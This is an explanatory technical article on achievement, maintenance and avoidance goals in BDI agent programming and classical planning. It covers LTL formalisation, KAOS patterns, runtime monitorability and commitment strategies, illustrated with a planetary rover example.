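# Achievement, maintenance and avoidance goals in agent programming and planning

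## What is a goal in a BDI agent or a planner?

A software agent is a program that runs for some time in an environment it can sense and change, and chooses its own actions. An automated planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions after which the goal holds. People who build these programs must write goals in a form a machine can use, and they distinguish several types. An *achievement goal* requires a condition to hold at some time, a *maintenance goal* requires it to hold throughout a period, and an *avoidance goal* requires that it never come to hold.

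A planetary rover might have one goal of each type: visit a certain site (achievement), keep its battery at 20% or more (maintenance) and never enter a crater (avoidance). Stating these goals is easier than explaining what it means for a program to *have* them. The most developed explanation comes from belief-desire-intention (BDI) designs, which have roots in the philosophy of action.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

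BDI stands for the belief-desire-intention model. One common philosophical account, which the philosopher Michael Bratman calls the desire-belief model in *Two Faces of Intention*, reduces an intention to certain desires and beliefs. On this account, to intend to go to the bookshop is to want a book and to believe that the shop has it. Bratman (1987), the book that later BDI work cites as its origin, instead treats intentions as elements of partial plans, and holds that these plans have their own role in a person's further reasoning.

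*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) made that job clearer by sketching a computer architecture around it. The paper addresses the problem that reasoning takes time, during which the world can change. Someone who plans to attend a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and arranges the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there, rather than reconsidering all her options every few minutes. Her plans can be incomplete. She may decide to buy a book and leave open whether to pay by card or in cash, but a plan to spend all her cash at lunch would then rule out paying in cash.

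The architecture imitates this with a filter, which removes options that conflict with existing plans before the program compares them, unless they meet an override condition that reopens the plan. The designer has to tune those conditions. If too many events reopen the plan, it no longer saves any reasoning, and if too few do, the agent carries on through changes that should have stopped it.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned the idea into an engineering proposal, with air traffic management as their main example. In their usage, beliefs, desires and intentions are parts of a program's state. Beliefs are whatever component holds information about the environment, whether a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions, and that information may be wrong. Desires are the system's objectives and their priorities. A system can have many objectives at once, and they can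 conflict, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway. Intentions are the course of action the system has currently chosen.

A stored intention lets an agent keep to a decision until it has reason to reconsider. Classical decision theory would have the system recompute the best action whenever the situation changes, while a conventional program, once started, runs to the end. Rao and Georgeff argue that both policies fail when the environment changes about as fast as the system can compute, because constant recomputation uses up the time available for acting and blind execution carries out plans that no longer work. In OASIS, the air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, the sequencing agent settles on a landing order and keeps to it while it believes that the next aircraft can still make its assigned time, so a shift in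 the wind does not by itself trigger a new calculation.

The argument depends on the system being able to recognise a significant change instantly, an assumption Rao and Georgeff state openly. The argument also applies only to agents with limited computing time. Bratman and colleagues grant that continuously maximising expected utility may be a plausible model for an idealised agent without such limits.

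*BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, equates goals with desires and reserves "intention" for a commitment to achieve a particular goal. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) adds the usual constraint that an agent's intentions must be consistent with one another, while its desires need not be. The rover can therefore have goals to visit both a northern site and a southern site while intending only one of the trips for now.

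### One pass through the cycle

A BDI agent runs in a loop. Its programmer supplies initial beliefs, a library of plans and often initial goals. *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020) describes each plan as having a head and a body. The head consists of a trigger (the event the plan responds to) and a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be suitable). The body lists actions, tests and subgoals. For the rover, one pass through the loop goes roughly as follows.

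1. **Perceive.** The program collects sensor readings and messages. The battery stands at 74%, and a message from Earth requests a visit to the site.
2. **Update beliefs.** The new battery level replaces the old one in the belief base, the stored list of what the agent takes to be true. Some systems also check here whether new information contradicts old.
3. **Select a goal.** The request becomes a candidate goal, and the program decides whether to pursue it now, given its other goals and the plans already under way.
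4. **Choose a plan.** The interpreter, the part of the program that runs the loop, finds the *relevant* plans, whose triggers match the goal. From these it keeps the *applicable* ones, whose context conditions are true according to the belief base. If the northern route requires daylight and it is night, only the southern route remains. The chosen plan becomes an intention.
5. **Act.** The interpreter executes one step of the plan. The step may be an action, such as driving ten metres, or a subgoal, such as reaching a ridge. A subgoal goes back into the queue of events, and on a later pass the interpreter places a plan for it on top of the plan that needed it.

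Then the loop starts again. The interpreter typically executes only a step or so per pass, so the rover can respond to a falling battery level halfway along its route.

Published versions divide the work differently. The interpreter in the survey by de Silva and colleagues has four steps and treats choosing a goal as part of choosing a plan. The loop in Rao and Georgeff's paper ends each pass by removing desires and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible, and a separate literature covers the exact rules for that removal. Agiollo and Omicini also map agents built on large language models onto the scheme, where the text that stores the agent's understanding of the world takes the place of the belief base.

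### Goals to do and goals to be

The kind of goal in step 3 varies between agent languages. A *procedural goal*, or "goal to do", is a goal to carry out actions. A *declarative goal*, or "goal to be", describes a state of the world. In the blocks world, a standard toy domain, `pickup(block1)` is a procedural goal, while "block 1 is on block 2 and block 2 is on block 3" is a declarative one.

Procedural and declarative goals can lead to different behaviour when actions do not have their expected effects. Suppose that a rover plans to drive 200 metres north to a site, but its wheels slip and it stops 30 metres short. A procedural goal to drive the route is finished because the plan ran to its end, but a declarative goal to be at the site is still unfulfilled, and the program can use it to produce another plan. If the rover turns out to be at the site already, the declarative goal has no further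 use, and de Silva and colleagues hold that a rational agent should not have as a goal a state it believes already obtains. Procedural goals are generally not tied to the belief base in this way, so a change in the agent's beliefs will not remove them. Because a declarative goal does depend on beliefs, a rover with a faulty position estimate may drop the goal before it reaches the site.

Most agent languages treat achievement goals either procedurally or declaratively. PRS (the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first BDI implementations), JACK, Jason and Jadex treat them procedurally, while GOAL, 2APL and later versions of 3APL treat them declaratively. Jason programmers can still imitate declarative goals, with success and failure conditions, through patterns of plan rules.

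*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) arranges the many goal types then in the literature in a single tree. The tree first divides goals into action-based (procedural) and state-based (declarative) goals. The action-based branch contains the *perform goal*, a goal to execute a task, which succeeds when a plan for the task has run to completion. The state-based branch divides again, according to whether the goal concerns a single state or many. A *query goal* is a goal to be in a state where the agent has some piece of information, such as whether the drill has jammed. An *achievement goal* also requires its condition to hold in just one state, while a *maintenance goal* requires its condition to hold in each of many states. Avoidance has no branch of its own, so the rover's duty to stay out of craters would have to go under maintenance, as a goal to keep "not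 in a crater" true.

### Goals and specifications

The tree classifies goals but doesn't include a definition that covers them all. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose, as a first attempt, that a goal is a mental attitude representing preferred progressions of a system. A progression is a course of events, made up of states and the steps between them, so the definition covers goals about actions as well as situations. The system may be the agent alone, or may include its environment and other agents. A goal is fulfilled if what happens is one of the preferred progressions.

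They then find this too weak, because an agent with a goal usually acts on it. The final version limits the progressions to those "that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about".

This addition separates a goal from a specification. An engineer verifying lift software may specify that the doors never open between floors and prove that the program complies. The statement is then true of every run of the lift, but the program doesn't contain or use it. On the 2008 definition, a goal is something the agent itself uses to decide what to do. The paper concedes that one could build an agent entirely from plans that happen to bring about the desired course of events. The "goals" of such an agent would be a specification kept by its designer.

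Two rovers could drive to the same site, one by following a fixed route and the other by storing the goal of being there and generating the same route from it. While the route is clear, an observer could not tell them apart. If a rockfall blocks it, the first rover has nothing left to execute, but the second can make a new plan. The difference is in what each program would do if something went wrong, so a record of one successful trip does not reveal it.

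The definition fits suspended goals loosely. Agents often suspend a goal to deal with something more urgent, and they put no effort into it while it is suspended. The paper argues that the effort is only postponed, because suspended goals become active again as soon as this is possible and useful. That seems fair for a pause of an hour, but less so for one of several years. The term "mental attitude" also suggests more than the architecture requires. An entry in the goal base, the stored list of the agent's current goals, is enough if the program consults it when choosing and revising plans.

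### The goal of a classical planner

Classical planning defines a goal more narrowly. In the formulation that *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) uses as background, a planning task includes an initial state *s*₀, a set of actions with preconditions and effects, and a goal condition *G*. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Executing it from *s*₀ produces a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, and the plan solves the task if and only if *G* is true in the last state, *s*ₙ.

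That test does not cover the states in between. A plan can solve the task "be at the site with at least 20% charge, outside any crater" even if it takes the rover across a crater floor and lets the battery fall to 5% before recharging it at the site. Zaman and Neary illustrate the same gap with a robot that has to move two blocks from one tray to another. Without further constraints, the plan carries the blocks through a danger region and in the wrong order, yet it is still valid for the stated goal. A modeller can sometimes avoid this by writing the restriction into the preconditions of the actions, so that no action leads into a crater. The restriction is then part of the description of what the rover can do rather than part of the goal. Some planners accept goals about the whole course of events, but they need extra machinery.

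A planner also uses its goal for less time than an agent does. It searches for a plan, returns it and stops. Bratman and colleagues complained in 1988 that planning systems typically built their plans before execution, on the assumption that the starting conditions would not change in the meantime. If a robot's wheels slip while it is carrying out the plan, another component has to detect the problem and call the planner again.

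### Traces and temporal operators

To state goals about a whole course of events, both fields borrow a notation from logic. A *trace* is the sequence of states that a system passes through as it runs. Here is a short one for the rover:

| State | Location | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | base | 90% |
| *s*₁ | plain | 60% |
| *s*₂ | site | 35% |
| *s*₃ | plain | 22% |
| *s*₄ | base | 100% |

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a logic for statements about traces. It descends from the tense logic that the philosopher Arthur Prior developed from the 1950s on, which has operators for "it will at some time be the case that" and "it will always be the case that" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Temporal Logic*, 1999). Prior's operators cover only later moments, whereas the LTL versions also cover the present state. Three LTL operators are relevant here.

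- **◇φ, "eventually φ"**, is true at a state if φ holds in that state or in some later one. At *s*₀, ◇(at site) is true because of *s*₂.
- **□φ, "always φ"**, is true at a state if φ holds there and in every later state. At *s*₀, □(battery ≥ 20%) is true, since the lowest level on the trace is 22%.
- **φ U ψ, "φ until ψ"**, is true at a state if ψ holds there or later and φ holds in every state before that point. At *s*₀, (battery ≥ 50%) U (at site) is true. The drop to 35% at *s*₂ does no harm, because the rover has arrived by then. Had it never arrived, the formula would be false however full the battery.

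"Eventually" (◇) and "always" (□) are both defined using "until" (U). ◇φ abbreviates *true* U φ, and □φ abbreviates ¬◇¬φ, since a condition always holds exactly when its negation never does. "Always" means up to the final state for a plan with a last step, and forever for an agent with no planned end.

The goal types in the 2008 tree can be written as formulas using these operators. The table adds two more types, the avoidance goal and a maintenance goal with an end point.

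| Goal | Rover example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | Visit the site | ◇(at site) |
| Maintain | Keep the battery at 20% or more | □(battery ≥ 20%) |
| Maintain for a period | The same, until back at base | (battery ≥ 20%) U (at base) |
| Avoid | Never enter a crater | □¬(in crater) |
| Perform | Take a photograph | ◇done(photograph) |
| Query | Find out whether the drill has jammed | ◇(B *jammed* ∨ B ¬*jammed*) |

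In the last row, B stands for "the agent believes that". Work outside the BDI tradition also uses LTL. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a goal as an LTL expression that a trajectory of states and actions either satisfies or doesn't, and forms longer tasks by requiring several such goals to be met in a set order.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues observe that any property that picks out a set of traces could in principle be a goal, though it may not be possible to build an agent that can pursue it. Even for a simple goal, a formula leaves much of the agent's behaviour unspecified. ◇(at site) is true of the trace above, in which the rover drives home after its visit, but also of traces in which it parks at the site for good or leaves and returns every day for years. Which of these happens depends on conditions that the 2008 architecture attaches to each goal separately. The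 program checks these conditions against its beliefs to decide when to activate, suspend or drop the goal.

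## How do achievement, maintenance and avoidance goals differ formally?

A goal's formula covers the state of a trace in which the agent adopts the goal and all later states. The achievement goal ◇φ requires φ to hold in at least one of these states, the maintenance goal □φ requires φ to hold in all of them, and the avoidance goal □¬ψ requires ψ to hold in none of them. In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) evaluate their goal formulas over infinite traces, where φ and ψ are conditions on a single state, such as "at the site". A rover that is already at the site when it adopts ◇(at site) satisfies the goal immediately. A rover that adopts □(battery ≥ 20%) with its battery at 15% fails the goal regardless of what it does next.

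### Avoidance as the maintenance of a negation

An achievement goal requires φ to hold in some state, while a maintenance goal requires it to hold in every state. Avoidance adds nothing to the logic, because avoiding ψ is the same as maintaining ¬ψ, and maintaining φ is the same as avoiding ¬φ. For example, keeping the battery at 20% or more is the same goal as never letting it fall below 20%, and a program that handles only the formulas cannot distinguish the two wordings.

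The goal of avoiding ψ, □¬ψ, is equivalent to ¬◇ψ, the negation of the goal of achieving ψ. Every trace therefore satisfies exactly one of the two goals.

*A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, a short forerunner of the 2011 paper by Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk, has a goal type for refraining from φ until τ, written (¬φ) U τ. The 2011 paper has only φ U τ, which also covers refraining because φ may itself be a negation.

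### The KAOS patterns

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do before anyone builds it, have often used a separate name for avoidance goals. Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas did so in 1993 in KAOS, a method for deriving software requirements from goals. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a 2001 survey by van Lamsweerde, lists five KAOS patterns and groups them by their effect on a system's behaviour. *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model* (Matulevičius and Heymans, 2005) gives a one-line definition of each pattern except Optimise, and these definitions translate directly into LTL.

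| Pattern | Requirement | Formula | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | φ eventually holds | ◇φ | generates it |
| Cease | φ eventually stops holding | ◇¬φ | generates it |
| Maintain | φ always holds | □φ | restricts it |
| Avoid | φ never holds | □¬φ | restricts it |
| Optimise | some quality is as good as it can be | none | compares alternatives |

Cease is the negative wording of Achieve, and Avoid is the negative wording of Maintain, so the top four rows contain only two temporal forms. There is no logical reason to name all four, and other methods don't. Regev and Wegmann (2005), in *Where do Goals Come from*, compare KAOS with GBRAM, the Goal Based Requirements Analysis Method, which treats avoidance as part of maintenance. GBRAM's keywords for spotting maintenance goals in documents include "avoid" as well as "keep" and "ensure".

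A separate name for avoidance goals is useful in practice. Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers use goal types to guide them in finding goals, refining them and checking them for gaps. One way to find goals is to list the current system's problems and negate each one. An engineer who starts from "two trains end up on the same stretch of track" arrives at an Avoid goal whose name states the hazard.

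The two wordings also tend to lead to different designs. As Matulevičius and Heymans explain, KAOS engineers implement goals by attaching conditions to a system's operations. A required precondition marks the states in which the system may perform an operation, and a required trigger marks those in which it must. A precondition on driving, "no crater ahead", may be enough to keep a rover out of craters. Preconditions alone will not keep its battery charged, because the battery drains even while the rover sits still, so the rover also needs a trigger that sends it back to charge. This difference comes from how batteries and craters behave, not from the formulas. If the crater's edge were crumbling towards a parked rover, avoidance would need a trigger too.

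### What a finite run can settle

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but anyone watching a rover has seen only a finite part of its trace, so only some goals can be settled by observation. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), lecture notes on checking systems while they run, defines the two basic cases. A formula is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy it. It is a *co-safety property* if every trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could violate it.

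The achievement goal ◇(at site) is a co-safety property. Once the rover reaches the site, the goal is satisfied whatever happens next. No finite trace can refute it, because a rover that has not yet arrived could still do so later. The maintenance goal □(battery ≥ 20%) is a safety property. A single reading of 19% violates it permanently, but no finite series of readings can confirm it, because the battery could still drop below 20% later. Avoidance goals are safety properties for the same reason, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) uses "*f* never occurs" as its example of one.

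A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace state by state and outputs "true", "false" or "?". Bollig proves that no later state can change a "true" or "false" output. The output can therefore change only from "?" to "true" for an achievement goal, and only from "?" to "false" for a maintenance or avoidance goal. So the formula □φ never counts as accomplished. If an agent should eventually stop maintaining something, its programmer has to supply the stopping rule separately, as part of the goal's life cycle.

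These results assume that anything could happen next, and Bollig states explicitly that the monitor treats the system as a black box. An observer who knows how the system works can sometimes conclude more. In one of Bollig's examples, a system waits for a while, then shows either an error or a different signal, and after that never does anything new. Someone who knows this can confirm "no error ever occurs" as soon as the other signal appears. A rover that believes its wheel motors have burnt out can likewise conclude that it will never reach the site. An agent that gives up an achievement goal as impossible relies on beliefs of this kind, because the trace alone would never justify giving up.

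Plain maintenance is a safety property, but Bollig classifies maintenance with an end point, *p* U *r*, as co-safety and not safety. An example is (battery ≥ 20%) U (at base). Some violations show up in a finite run, for instance when the battery drops to 15% before the rover reaches base. But a rover that stays away from base forever with a well-charged battery also violates the formula, because "until" requires it to reach base eventually, and no finite part of its run proves that it won't.

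This mixture follows from Alpern and Schneider's theorem that every property of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a *liveness property* (one that no finite run can rule out). Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a different, computer-checked proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. In the battery example, the safety part is that the charge never drops below 20% before the rover is at base. The liveness part is ◇(at base), an ordinary achievement goal.

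In van Lamsweerde's wording, a KAOS Maintain goal requires a property to hold permanently unless some other property holds. The other property never has to become true, so a rover that keeps its charge and never goes home satisfies the goal of staying charged "unless at base". Logicians call this weaker connective "weak until" and write it W. The formula φ W τ is true if φ U τ is true or if φ holds forever, and it is a safety property.

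### Reactive maintenance

In practice, keeping a condition true often means restoring it after it has failed. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a reactive maintenance goal, for which the agent waits until the condition φ fails before acting. They express it as □(¬φ → ◇φ), meaning that whenever φ is false, it becomes true later.

The formula □(¬φ → ◇φ) is equivalent to the shorter □◇φ. Suppose the first formula is true. In any state where φ holds, so does ◇φ, because ◇ covers the present, and in any other state the formula guarantees ◇φ. So ◇φ holds in every state, which means □◇φ is true. Conversely, if ◇φ holds in every state, then so does ¬φ → ◇φ, because an implication is true whenever its consequent is.

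On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ holds infinitely often, which is much weaker than what most people mean by maintaining something. If φ is "the battery is above 20%", a trace satisfies the formula even if the battery keeps returning above 20% for only one state at a time, with ever longer gaps in between. The formula also doesn't require the agent itself to restore the condition.

No finite run can determine whether the goal succeeds or fails either, because any finite run can be continued with φ true forever, so that the goal succeeds, or with φ false forever, so that it fails. Amjad and colleagues apply this argument to a standard pattern from software verification, "every request is eventually acknowledged", and conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for such a property. Reactive maintenance follows the same pattern, with a failure as the request and its repair as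 the acknowledgement. Bollig also classifies □◇*p* as neither safety nor co-safety, and as not monitorable.

A deadline would fix this. If ○ means "in the next state", the formula □(¬φ → (○φ ∨ ○○φ)) requires that whenever φ fails, it holds again within two states. This is a safety property, because three failing states in a row refute it. Dastani and colleagues leave the "next" operator out of their goal language, so a programmer using that language would have to put a timer into the state.

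The following eight-state trace shows how the formulas differ. Each entry is the verdict a monitor with no knowledge of the system could give after observing that state.

| State | Location | Battery | ◇(at site) | □(battery ≥ 20%) | □¬(in crater) | □◇(battery ≥ 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | base | 90% | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| *s*₁ | plain | 70% | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| *s*₂ | site | 50% | true | ? | ? | ? |
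| *s*₃ | plain | 35% | true | ? | ? | ? |
| *s*₄ | plain | 18% | true | false | ? | ? |
| *s*₅ | plain | 12% | true | false | ? | ? |
| *s*₆ | base | 60% | true | false | ? | ? |
| *s*₇ | base | 100% | true | false | ? | ? |

Leaving the site at *s*₃ does not undo the achievement, and recharging at *s*₆ does not undo the maintenance failure. The last two columns are both open, but driving into a crater at *s*₈ would change the avoidance column to "false", whereas nothing that happens at *s*₈ or later could change the reactive column. With the two-state deadline added, the rover is within its limit so far, since the battery fell short at *s*₄ and *s*₅ and was back above 20% at *s*₆. If the run were complete at *s*₇, as a plan's run is, every column would have a definite answer, but that requires the separate finite-trace semantics that planners use.

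### Achieve, then maintain

Many everyday tasks combine these types. Dastani and colleagues take a personal assistant program that books a meeting. It isn't enough for the meeting to be in everyone's diary at one moment, because diaries change. The participants have to stay available until the meeting takes place, and if a key person drops out, the assistant should negotiate a new time. The paper represents this goal as

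◇(*scheduled* ∧ (*available* U *held*)).

The assistant must also not book any travel before the budget has approval:

(¬*travel booked*) U *budget approved*.

The paper generalises from these examples to five ways in which a condition φ can apply to many states. It implements them using only two basic goals, A(φ) to achieve φ and M(φ, τ) to maintain φ until τ. M(φ, ⊥) means maintaining φ indefinitely, because ⊥ is a condition that is never true. The last column below applies the safety and co-safety tests to each pattern, assuming that φ, τ and τ′ can be true or false independently of one another.

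| Goal | Where φ must hold | Basic goals | What a finite run can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| □φ | in every state | A(φ) if φ is false, then M(φ, ⊥) | violation only |
| φ U τ | from the start until τ | A(φ) if φ is false, then M(φ, τ) | satisfaction, and some violations |
| ◇(τ ∧ □φ) | from some τ state onwards | A(φ ∧ τ) if needed, then M(φ, ⊥) | neither |
| ◇(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | from some τ state until τ′ | A(φ ∧ τ) if needed, then M(φ, τ′) | satisfaction only |
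| □(τ → (φ U τ′)) | from each τ state until τ′ | M(φ, τ′) each time τ and φ hold | some violations |

The simple achievement goal ◇φ becomes A(φ), unless the agent already believes φ, in which case it has nothing left to do.

The meeting follows the fourth row. The agent keeps two goal bases, one for temporal formulas and one for basic goals. At the start nobody has scheduled the meeting, so the agent sets the formula aside and adopts A(*available* ∧ *scheduled*). It aims for both conditions together because it can start maintaining availability only when everyone is available. Once it believes both hold, it takes up the formula again, replaces it with M(*available*, *held*), and drops that goal after the meeting.

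The travel rule follows the second row. Nobody has booked travel yet, so the agent can adopt M(¬*travel booked*, *budget approved*) directly.

The fifth row fits a recurring version of the travel rule, in which travel is forbidden whenever the money runs out, until someone approves a new budget. The agent never removes the formula, because the money may run out again. It also adopts no achievement goal. If the money runs out when the forbidden booking is already in place, the goal has failed, and no later action can change that.

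Dastani and colleagues prove that the resulting traces satisfy the formulas, assuming the agent handles A and M correctly. This is useful to programmers because several agent languages already have achieve and maintain goals. To these, a programmer has to add the goal base for temporal formulas and the rules that decide when to set a formula aside or replace it with a basic goal. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about A and M, and the proofs cover less than the table might suggest.

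The proofs are about the sequence of the agent's *beliefs*, so a rover with a faulty battery sensor could satisfy its maintenance goal while the real battery ran flat. For □φ and φ U τ, the proofs cover only the case in which the agent already believes φ when it starts to maintain it. If φ is false when the agent adopts □φ, the formula is false of the trace from that point, however well the agent performs. An agent that first achieves φ and then maintains it satisfies the weaker goal ◇□φ, "eventually always φ", which is probably what the programmer wanted but is not the formula in the goal base.

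The assumption about M(φ, τ) is also stronger than it looks, because unless τ is ⊥, it includes a guarantee that τ will eventually happen. In the travel example, this means the budget is guaranteed to be approved, although the paper says that approval may be completely outside the agent's control. If approval never comes, an assistant that books nothing still fails its goal, because "until" is false when its end point never arrives. "Unless" (weak until, W) seems closer to what the user meant. It would also fix the indefinite case, where the paper at one point equates □φ with φ U ⊥ but notes in a later proof that φ U ⊥ is false in LTL. With weak until the equation is correct, since φ W ⊥ is true exactly when φ always holds.

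M(φ, τ) also assumes that φ never lapses, so the agent has nothing to repair. Winikoff and colleagues had mentioned a weaker alternative, in which φ may be false for a short while. In the meeting example, if a participant drops out on Tuesday, the formula can still come true, because ◇ allows a later state in which the meeting has a new time and everyone can attend. But by then the agent has replaced the formula with M(*available*, *held*). The paper's general rules for a lapse suspend this goal until everyone is available again but do not generate a goal to find another time. A programmer who wants the renegotiation described at the start of the paper has to add it.

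### Satisfying and maximising

Every formula in this section divides traces into those that satisfy the goal and those that don't, without ranking the traces in either group. A rover whose charge never falls below 21% satisfies □(battery ≥ 20%) as well as one whose charge never falls below 90%. Similarly, a single dip to 19% violates the formula as much as a battery that runs out on the first day.

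Suppose the rover is instructed to collect as many rock samples as possible. For any number *n*, "at some time the rover holds at least *n* samples" is an achievement goal, and a rover with 12 samples has satisfied it for every *n* up to 12. But none of these goals is equivalent to the instruction, because whether 12 is as many as possible depends on what else the rover could have done, which its trace does not record.

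"As much as possible" is an ordering of traces, so it is not an achievement, maintenance or avoidance goal. One could instead define the goal as the set of traces that reach the highest number of samples reachable. That might count as a goal for van Riemsdijk and colleagues, who allow in principle any property that picks out a set of traces. But the set would change whenever the rover's options changed, and it would be empty if the rover could always have collected one more sample. The preference still makes sense in that case, since 13 samples are better than 12.

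The fifth KAOS goal pattern, Optimise, favours behaviours that better ensure some "soft" property, according to van Lamsweerde. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) similarly divides the goals of autonomous systems into conditions on states and preferences to optimise. The conditions include a vehicle's destination (achievement) and a thermostat's range of acceptable temperatures (maintenance). Preferences, such as minimising travel time, provide no condition for deciding when the goal has been satisfied.

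In requirements engineering, a "soft" goal is a vague one, with no clear-cut test of satisfaction, for example that a system should be easy to use. "Minimise the distance" is not vague in this sense, since anyone can compare the lengths of two routes, but it lacks a threshold. An engineer can supply one by replacing "as short as possible" with "under 40 kilometres", which a route either meets or fails. A route of 39 kilometres then counts the same as one of 12, though.

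A system can also use both goals and preferences while keeping them separate. In Molina's example of a self-driving car, the passenger may set a destination and a preference for a cheap journey over a fast one. A journey succeeds if it reaches the destination, and the preference is a reason to choose one successful journey over another.

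## When does an agent drop an achievement goal?

The formula ◇(at site) does not specify what a rover should do after it reaches the site. The rover stops trying to get there because its program removes the goal from the goal base. The program does this when the rover holds a belief that counts as a *drop condition* for the goal. A *commitment strategy* determines which beliefs are drop conditions.

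### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* made the conditions for dropping a goal central to a theory of intention. An agent keeps a *persistent goal* as long as it believes that the goal has not been achieved but still could be. A "fanatical" commitment ends only when the agent believes that the goal has been achieved or is impossible. If the commitment is "relativised", the agent may also drop the goal when some further condition holds, for instance when the person who set the task has withdrawn it.

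Cohen and Levesque defined intentions in terms of an agent's beliefs and goals over time. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff instead treated intention as a basic concept in their logic. This let them define several strategies for keeping or abandoning an intention, three of which became standard. The table follows Sardina and Padgham's summary in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*.

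| The agent comes to believe that | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| it has achieved the goal | drops | drops | drops |
| the goal is impossible | keeps | drops | drops |
| the reason for the goal has gone | keeps | keeps | drops |

The labels vary between papers. Cohen and Levesque's "fanatical" agent gives up impossible goals, so it counts as single-minded in this table. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, use "fanatical" for blind commitment.

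A blindly committed rover with broken wheels keeps planning routes until its battery is flat. It may even keep its goal forever, because Rao and Georgeff's logic uses a weak "until", which doesn't require the rover ever to succeed. An open-minded rover avoids this, but one mistaken message that the visit is no longer needed is enough to end its trip. Braubach and Pokahr, citing earlier experiments, say that the best strategy depends heavily on the environment, and that agents need more freedom to revise their goals when the environment changes faster.

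### Five properties of goals

In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues drew on earlier theories to list five properties that a rational agent's goals should have.

- *Persistent*: the agent deletes a goal only when it succeeds or when there is another good reason.
- *Unachieved*: the agent does not pursue a condition that already holds. If the condition becomes true halfway through a plan, the agent abandons the rest of the plan and counts the goal as a success.
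- *Possible*: the agent drops the goal, as a failure, when a stated failure condition becomes true.
- *Known*: the agent has a record of its goals, without which it could not compare them.
- *Consistent*: the agent does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time.

Consistency is the most disputed of these. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues allow an agent to have the goals of being at home and of being at the movies, because it can achieve one after the other. But the agent may not infer a goal of being in both places at once.

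To get the first three properties, Winikoff and colleagues write a goal as Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), meaning "achieve *s* using the plans *P*, and fail if *f* becomes true". Execution ends at the first state in which *s* or *f* holds, and never ends if there is no such state. Their example is a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table. It jumps onto a chair, intending to jump from there to the table, but a person moves the chair out of range. The cat makes a new plan to reach the table by way of a shelf, but finds food on the shelf and eats it. The goal succeeded even though the first plan failed and the cat never finished the second.

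### The construct g(C, E, S, π)

In a 2008 paper, van Riemsdijk and colleagues turned these ideas into a general data structure that represents a goal as a tuple g(C, E, S, π).

- π is the goal's current plan, or what is left of it. The symbol ε stands for an empty plan.
- S is the goal's state, either ACTIVE or SUSPENDED.
- C is a set of pairs ⟨condition, action⟩ that the interpreter checks while the plan is not empty. The action is ACTIVATE, SUSPEND or DROP.
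- E is a set of such pairs that the interpreter checks when the plan is empty, either because the agent has not made one yet or because it has finished.

The type of a goal depends on what the programmer puts into C and E. An achievement goal with success condition *s* and failure condition *f* is

A(*s*, *f*) ≡ g({⟨*s* ∨ *f*, DROP⟩}, {⟨*s* ∨ *f*, DROP⟩, ⟨true, ACTIVATE⟩}).

The definition leaves out S and π because they change as the program runs. Let *s* be "at the site" and *f* be "wheel motors dead". The goal then goes through these steps.

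1. **Adoption.** The goal enters the goal base in the state SUSPENDED, with the plan ε.
2. **Activation.** The plan is empty, so the interpreter checks E. The condition "true" always holds, and the goal becomes ACTIVE.
3. **First check.** If the rover believes it is already at the site, the interpreter drops the goal now. It could not do so earlier, because the rules only allow it to drop active goals.
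4. **Planning.** Otherwise a planning function takes the goal and the beliefs and returns a plan, such as the northern route.
5. **Execution.** The interpreter carries out the plan one step at a time. Before each step it checks C, and a drop condition that holds takes priority over the step.
6. **A plan that finishes too early.** The wheels slip and the route ends 30 metres short. The plan is now empty, but neither *s* nor *f* holds, so the rover makes another plan.
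7. **A plan that gets stuck.** A rockfall blocks the new route and the next step is impossible. A separate rule discards the plan and leaves the goal in place, so the rover plans again.
8. **Dropping.** The rover comes to believe that it is at the site. The interpreter removes the goal together with whatever remains of the plan.

The choice of *f* sets the commitment strategy. A(*s*, false) is a blind goal, because "false" never holds. A goal is single-minded if *f* covers the beliefs that make *s* impossible, and open-minded if *f* also covers the loss of the goal's motivation. The construct doesn't record why a goal ended, because success and failure trigger the same DROP and leave the goal base in the same state.

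The paper also defines a variant that always finishes its plan:

A′(*s*, *f*) ≡ g({}, {⟨*s* ∨ *f*, DROP⟩, ⟨true, ACTIVATE⟩}).

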